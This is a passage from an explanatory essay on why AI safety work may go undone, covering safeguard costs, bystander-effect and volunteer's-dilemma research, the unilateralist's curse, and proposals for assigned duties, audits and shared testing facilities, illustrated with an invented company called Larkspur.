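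The cost of safeguards matters most to companies that compete on price. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A filter that checked every step and added a dollar to each attempt would raise Anthropic's price by about 1% and DeepSeek's by 84%. A cheaper filter might be enough, but someone would have to design it.

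Followers may also choose the protections their own customers want. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking, in which an outsider takes over a customer's AI agent, than other Chinese open-weight models. But it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did. Z.ai's customers want their agents to resist hijackers, but most of the people a pathogen would kill are not its customers. Responsible Care likewise seems to have done more for the chemical companies' own plants than for the neighbours.

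A company also needs people who can make a method work. Suppose Larkspur wants to copy a leading lab's filter for questions about pathogens. The lab's paper explains how to train one, but Larkspur still needs thousands of examples of dangerous and harmless questions, and none of its 200 staff is a biologist. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that such data is a public good, which each developer would rather let someone else collect, and proposes making it publicly available. That would help Larkspur a great deal, but no one should publish a full list of the most dangerous questions.

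Even where cost, fit and staff all count against a method, the law could make a follower use it. Varian found that making one party pay for any damage isn't enough for weakest-link problems, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Under a negligence rule, which works better, the court sets a standard of care and whoever falls below it pays. A method that a leading lab has published and shown to work could become part of that standard, which would turn one company's best shot into a minimum for the others. But the threat of damages deters only companies that could pay them. Larkspur would be bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe, so a rule meant to change its behaviour has to apply before it releases the model.

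## Why each group may assume that another has the problem covered

A university researcher who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe may still leave the problem to the leading labs, which have whole teams working on safety. A smaller company may leave it to regulators, who may leave it to the companies because they understand the technology better. If each group is counting on another, work that all of them want may never get done. Psychologists call this tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it diffusion of responsibility. Laboratory experiments have found the effect many times. There is little direct evidence of it in AI, and disbelief in the risk or lack of money would explain much of the inaction just as well.

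### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese outside their homes and none had called the police. In 2007 Manning, Levine and Collins found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but by then the story had inspired decades of research. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses had itself kept people from helping. Each witness could see lights in other windows and suppose that somebody there was already doing something.

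Darley and Latané tested the idea on students at New York University, most of them women. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. She believed she was talking with other students, but their voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so she could not hear how the others reacted or discuss anything with them. One of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after 125 seconds the recording cut him off. Darley and Latané timed how long the student took to leave her room and find someone.

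| Who the student thought could hear the seizure | Students | Went for help before the voice was cut off | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| Herself and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Herself and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every participant who thought she was alone eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. The groups were small, with only 13 people in one of them, but the pattern is clear.

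The students who stayed put were not indifferent. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Personality measures such as alienation and acceptance of social responsibility did not predict who would help. The students denied that the presence of others had affected them, but the results show that it had.

The victim's chances of getting help depend on the whole group. If five real bystanders each had a 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one would go is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, practically the same as the 85% for one person who thinks she is alone. The victim would mainly have lost time. The chance that a lone bystander had gone for help within 45 seconds was about 50%, while the same calculation gives a group of five no chance of having done so.

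### How far the effect reaches

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people would help when alone, roughly 36% would help with others present. The effect was weaker when the bystanders knew each other and when the emergency was dangerous, perhaps because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. An AI catastrophe would be extremely dangerous, but that may not weaken the effect among AI researchers, because it is not at all clear to most of them that an emergency is under way.

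Victims get help much more often in real public emergencies than in laboratory ones. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 91% of them, and each extra bystander made it more likely that somebody would. On average, though, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so about three quarters did nothing.

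Philpot and colleagues point out that the footage can't show whether each person would have been more likely to help if they had been alone. It does show that someone in a reluctant crowd can still step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of this and similar camera studies, concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the key problem in serious emergencies. That conclusion is persuasive for street fights, which everyone present can see and a few people can stop, but it is less reassuring for a problem that is hard to see or that nearly everybody has to help solve.

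### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the bystanders' situation as a game. Each of *N* players decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, every player gets a benefit *b*. Each player who acts gives up an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything.

A player who acts is sure to end up with *b* − *c*. A player who abstains gets *b*, unless the other *N* − 1 players all abstain too. If every player abstains with the same probability *q*, abstaining is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. If that were more than *b* − *c*, everyone would prefer to abstain, and if it were less, everyone would prefer to act. The players will mix the two only if both are worth the same:

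*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so each player abstains with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The chance that all *N* abstain is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If *c* is a fifth of *b*, these formulas give the following results.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
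| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, each player predictably becomes less likely to volunteer. More surprisingly, the chance that nobody volunteers also rises, even though one volunteer is enough for a group of any size. For a player to remain undecided, the chance that all the others abstain must stay at 20%. But the player becomes less likely to volunteer when the others don't, so the chance that nobody volunteers rises towards 20%.

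In experiments, people in large groups volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that it became rarer for nobody to volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game once with each of 648 people, in groups of 3 to about 100. Everyone in a group gained €10 if at least one member volunteered. When volunteering cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the prediction. In a group of about 100, 21% volunteered, where the theory predicts less than 1%. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer at that price, while every group of 15 or more had at least one.

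The large groups succeeded wastefully, since about twenty people in the largest one paid when one would have been enough. Still, the experiments suggest that some people will act even in a field as big as AI, as the safety community did when it was tiny. Whether they are enough depends on what the problem requires.

### Why AI is a different game

The basic game gives everyone the same costs and benefits, but a leading lab has safety specialists and enormous computing power that Larkspur, the invented company, lacks. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, studied what happens when one player can act more cheaply. In their experiment a thief could steal 50 units from each of several victims, and any victim could pay to get everyone's money back. When all of them paid the same price, 47% acted in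 groups of two victims and 24% in groups of five. When one victim could do it for 25 units and the rest for 35, that victim acted 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, and the others almost never did. (The equations also allow an outcome in which the strong player acts least often, but real people didn't play that way.)

So a small advantage may be enough for everyone to leave a job to the same player without discussing it. In AI, the leading labs are the obvious choice. An academic who leaves alignment to them may be doing what people in the experiment did. That approach worked in the experiment because one action solved the problem for the whole group.

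Much safety work is weakest-link work, so leaving it all to the strongest developer fails even if that developer does its part perfectly. For example, Anthropic can't test Larkspur's model for dangerous abilities before Larkspur publishes it.

Volunteering can also be attractive in itself. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of a group. The member left out would get most of a bonus too if just one of the others gave up a small sum. Some subjects volunteered immediately, without waiting to see whether someone else would. They made up 36% of subjects when helping cost $1 and the donor got public recognition, but only 15% when it cost $4 and donors stayed anonymous. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that there are enough such people to overcome free-riding unless a task needs widespread participation.

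The leading labs get plenty of recognition for safety work, which helps them recruit researchers, win cautious customers and influence laws. That gives us good reason to expect them to keep publishing safety research, but little reason to expect the same of a company that nobody would notice. Companies can also talk to each other, unlike the students in their separate rooms. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can communicate freely. Presumably they would then agree on who should act, though rival companies might find it hard to decide which of them pays for the work.

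### Who AI developers hold responsible

The most direct evidence from AI is a 2023 study in which Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about how they saw their responsibility. They describe AI development as a supply chain of components and services. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which summarises their work, people in such a chain take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere.

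Suppose Larkspur trains a model, a second company adapts it for customer service, and the bank puts the result on its website. If the chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, Larkspur can point out that it never sold a financial adviser, the second company that it only adjusted the tone, and the bank that it can't see inside the product it bought. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment and adds that poor record-keeping makes it hard to find out which company could have fixed the problem. The same can happen inside one organisation. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), sharing responsibility among several teams or levels of management can dilute it until no single person has to answer for the outcome.

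Developers who care about preventing harm may also pass responsibility to others. The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) were committed to avoiding harm but ultimately placed the main responsibility on their users. One who worked on healthcare felt personally responsible for some users' wellbeing, perhaps because physical harm is easier to imagine. These studies deal mostly with everyday harms, so they show that AI developers can pass responsibility along, but not that they do so with the risk of extinction.

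Researchers' views are harder to interpret. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of AI researchers think the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, and interpreted this as a desire to take responsibility. But most of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and Ines, the hypothetical translation researcher, could agree with the statement while thinking of OpenAI rather than of herself. O'Donovan and colleagues also saw some signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. When researchers were asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter of their answers were about misuse, overuse or other things that users do.

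None of the surveys described earlier asked academics whether they think the companies are dealing with the risk. The closest evidence is that some researchers told Vael Gates in 2022 that normal development would solve the problem. Their answer implies that somebody will solve it, but not necessarily the companies.

Companies have been more explicit. The Future of Life Institute told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. DeepSeek has since published its own framework. The criticism is also a little unfair, because the Chinese government regulates AI and a company that follows its rules is not completely passive. Relying on those rules would be misplaced trust only if they left out the worst dangers. The national standards committee's latest framework warns that AI may develop beyond human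 control, but a warning is no substitute for testing models.

Mistral passes responsibility for safety to its customers, who it thinks can build in whatever controls they need. The leading labs ask for regulation because they think nobody has the problem covered, though asking can also be a way of passing responsibility to someone else.

### Four reasons for doing nothing

Latané and Darley later divided helping into five steps, summarised in *Intimate partner violence*, an article for nurses. A bystander has to notice the situation, see it as a problem, accept responsibility, know how to act, and act. People who stop at different steps look the same from outside, because none of them helps.

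At Larkspur, for example, half of the engineers don't know the arguments about AI risk, the head of research rejects them, and the chief executive accepts them but can't risk a delay. These reasons are enough to explain why the company tests nothing, even if nobody there assumes that someone else is handling the problem.

| Reason for doing nothing | What should change it | Signs of it in AI |
|---|---|---|
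| Not knowing of the risk | Information | Many researchers don't know basic safety concepts |
| Not believing in the risk | A better argument or a demonstration | Mistral's leaders play down the dangers of advanced AI |
| Being unable to afford to act | Money, or a rule that binds rivals too | Pause commitments that depend on competitors |
| Assuming that others have it covered | Learning that they don't | Interviews with developers, and reliance on government |

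A company can be unaware of a risk without anyone being at fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may keep what it knows about a risk confidential, or may not realise that it has created one. Some risks arise from the way several companies' components interact, and show up only when a customer starts using the finished system.

Division of labour is another, innocent explanation, though it resembles the last row of the table. Heart surgeons leave brain tumours to others because they specialise, not because responsibility is diffused. Ines may leave alignment to specialists for the same reason, and she would be right to if they had accepted the job and were able to do it. The labs have accepted much of it, but outside reviewers found that none of them had an explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so anyone who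 believes that part is covered is mistaken.

### How to tell the reasons apart

Asking people why they don't work on safety might not reveal the effect at all. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment sincerely said that the other listeners had not influenced them, and AI researchers may understand their own motives no better.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly divide a few hundred academics into three equal groups. They could tell the first group that no company got better than a C− for its plans to keep control of advanced AI, explain the risk itself to the second, and offer the third funding for six months of safety work. A year later, they could count how many in each group had started a safety project. If the academics had been relying on the labs, the low grades should lead more of them to start one. If they had never understood the danger, the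 explanation should have more effect, and if money was the obstacle, the offer should. Academics who didn't believe in the risk might take the money anyway, so the researchers would have to ask about their beliefs beforehand.

A company that had been relying on a rival's precautions should become more careful when the rival drops them, while one that fears losing ground should become less careful, because precautions now put it at a greater disadvantage. The weakened pause commitments are a small test of this. If the other three companies had been counting on Anthropic, they should have tightened their own rules when it weakened its commitment, but two of them had already loosened theirs and Meta soon did the same.

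The disadvantage of acting alone explains this pattern better than misplaced trust does, though four companies are too few to prove much, and new laws came into force at around the same time. Misplaced trust is more plausible among academics, who don't compete with the labs for customers and see less of what goes on inside them. It may also be common among companies that build on other people's models, and the interview evidence for it is strongest there.

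### When one person's alarm commits everyone

If everyone who is worried simply acts, they can create the opposite danger, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016 and called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can do something that affects everybody. If the members judge independently whether it is a good idea, the keenest member decides for all of them and is likely to have made the biggest mistake.

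Suppose ten research groups each find a reliable way to get instructions for a pathogen out of a popular open-weight model. Publishing the method would warn the world, but it would also show criminals how to use it, and nobody can recall the copies of the model. Assume that publication would do more harm than good, and that each group independently has a 5% chance of being alarmed enough to publish anyway. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty groups, it is about 64%.

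The same formula gave the seizure victim an 84% chance of help from five hesitant bystanders. Adding people who could act makes it more likely that someone will, which is useful if the action is good but dangerous if it is harmful.

The ten groups could protect themselves by agreeing that nobody publishes unless at least two groups think publishing is right. The chance of a harmful publication would then fall from 40% to 9%. But the rule could also block a warning that the world needs. If publishing were right and each group had a 30% chance of seeing that, the rule would lower the chance of publication from 97% to 85%.

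Most safety work carries no such danger. Two companies that run the same test on the same model waste some money, and a lab that pauses its own training doesn't force anyone else to stop. The curse applies to actions that others can't undo, such as publishing a dangerous method. It may also apply to starting an AI company out of distrust of the existing ones, since everyone then faces the added competition. Paul Berg, who put off his experiment with a tumour virus after colleagues questioned it, is a better model for such decisions.

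### Duties, audits and shared costs

Eighty-five per cent of the students went for help promptly when they thought nobody else could. Giving a specific person a specific duty is meant to recreate that situation in a crowd. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes doing this for safety-critical AI by working out the role and responsibilities of each person or organisation while a system is still in development. The article also reports a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies so that, for instance, the person who has to meet a launch date doesn't also decide whether the model is safe.

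*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing duties according to what each party contributes to a risk and what it knows, controls and could prevent. In the example of the bank's chatbot, only Larkspur can test the model before anyone else has it, so Larkspur should do that testing. The bank can see what customers ask and should watch for trouble. The company in between knows what it changed and should check whether the changes weakened any safeguards. The bank would remain mainly responsible for how it uses the system but could no longer be blamed for a flaw that only Larkspur could have found.

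Even the leading labs have gaps in responsibility for safety. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' consent. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At both companies, safety specialists may reasonably think the decision belongs to someone higher up, while executives may think the specialists would have objected if anything were wrong.

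A named duty does little when a company doesn't believe in the risk, because the company can appoint a safety officer and ignore her. Audits help with that. They also let each group see what the others are doing, and misplaced trust is possible only when nobody can. An academic who reads that a lab failed an inspection can't keep assuming that the lab has everything under control. But a superficial audit might be worse than none. If inspectors only check that a company followed its own procedures, as the certifiers of chemical plants seem to have done, a pass will reassure everyone about a danger that nobody has examined.

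Sharing the cost makes it easier to act. In the volunteer's dilemma with five players, reducing the cost from a fifth of the benefit to a tenth lowers the chance that nobody acts from 13% to 6%. Governments or the larger companies could pay for testing laboratories that any developer can use. Larkspur would then not have to hire its own biologists, and its chief executive could do what he already thinks is right. The head of research would still object to the delay, and shared funding gives nobody the power to overrule him, though a law requiring the test would.
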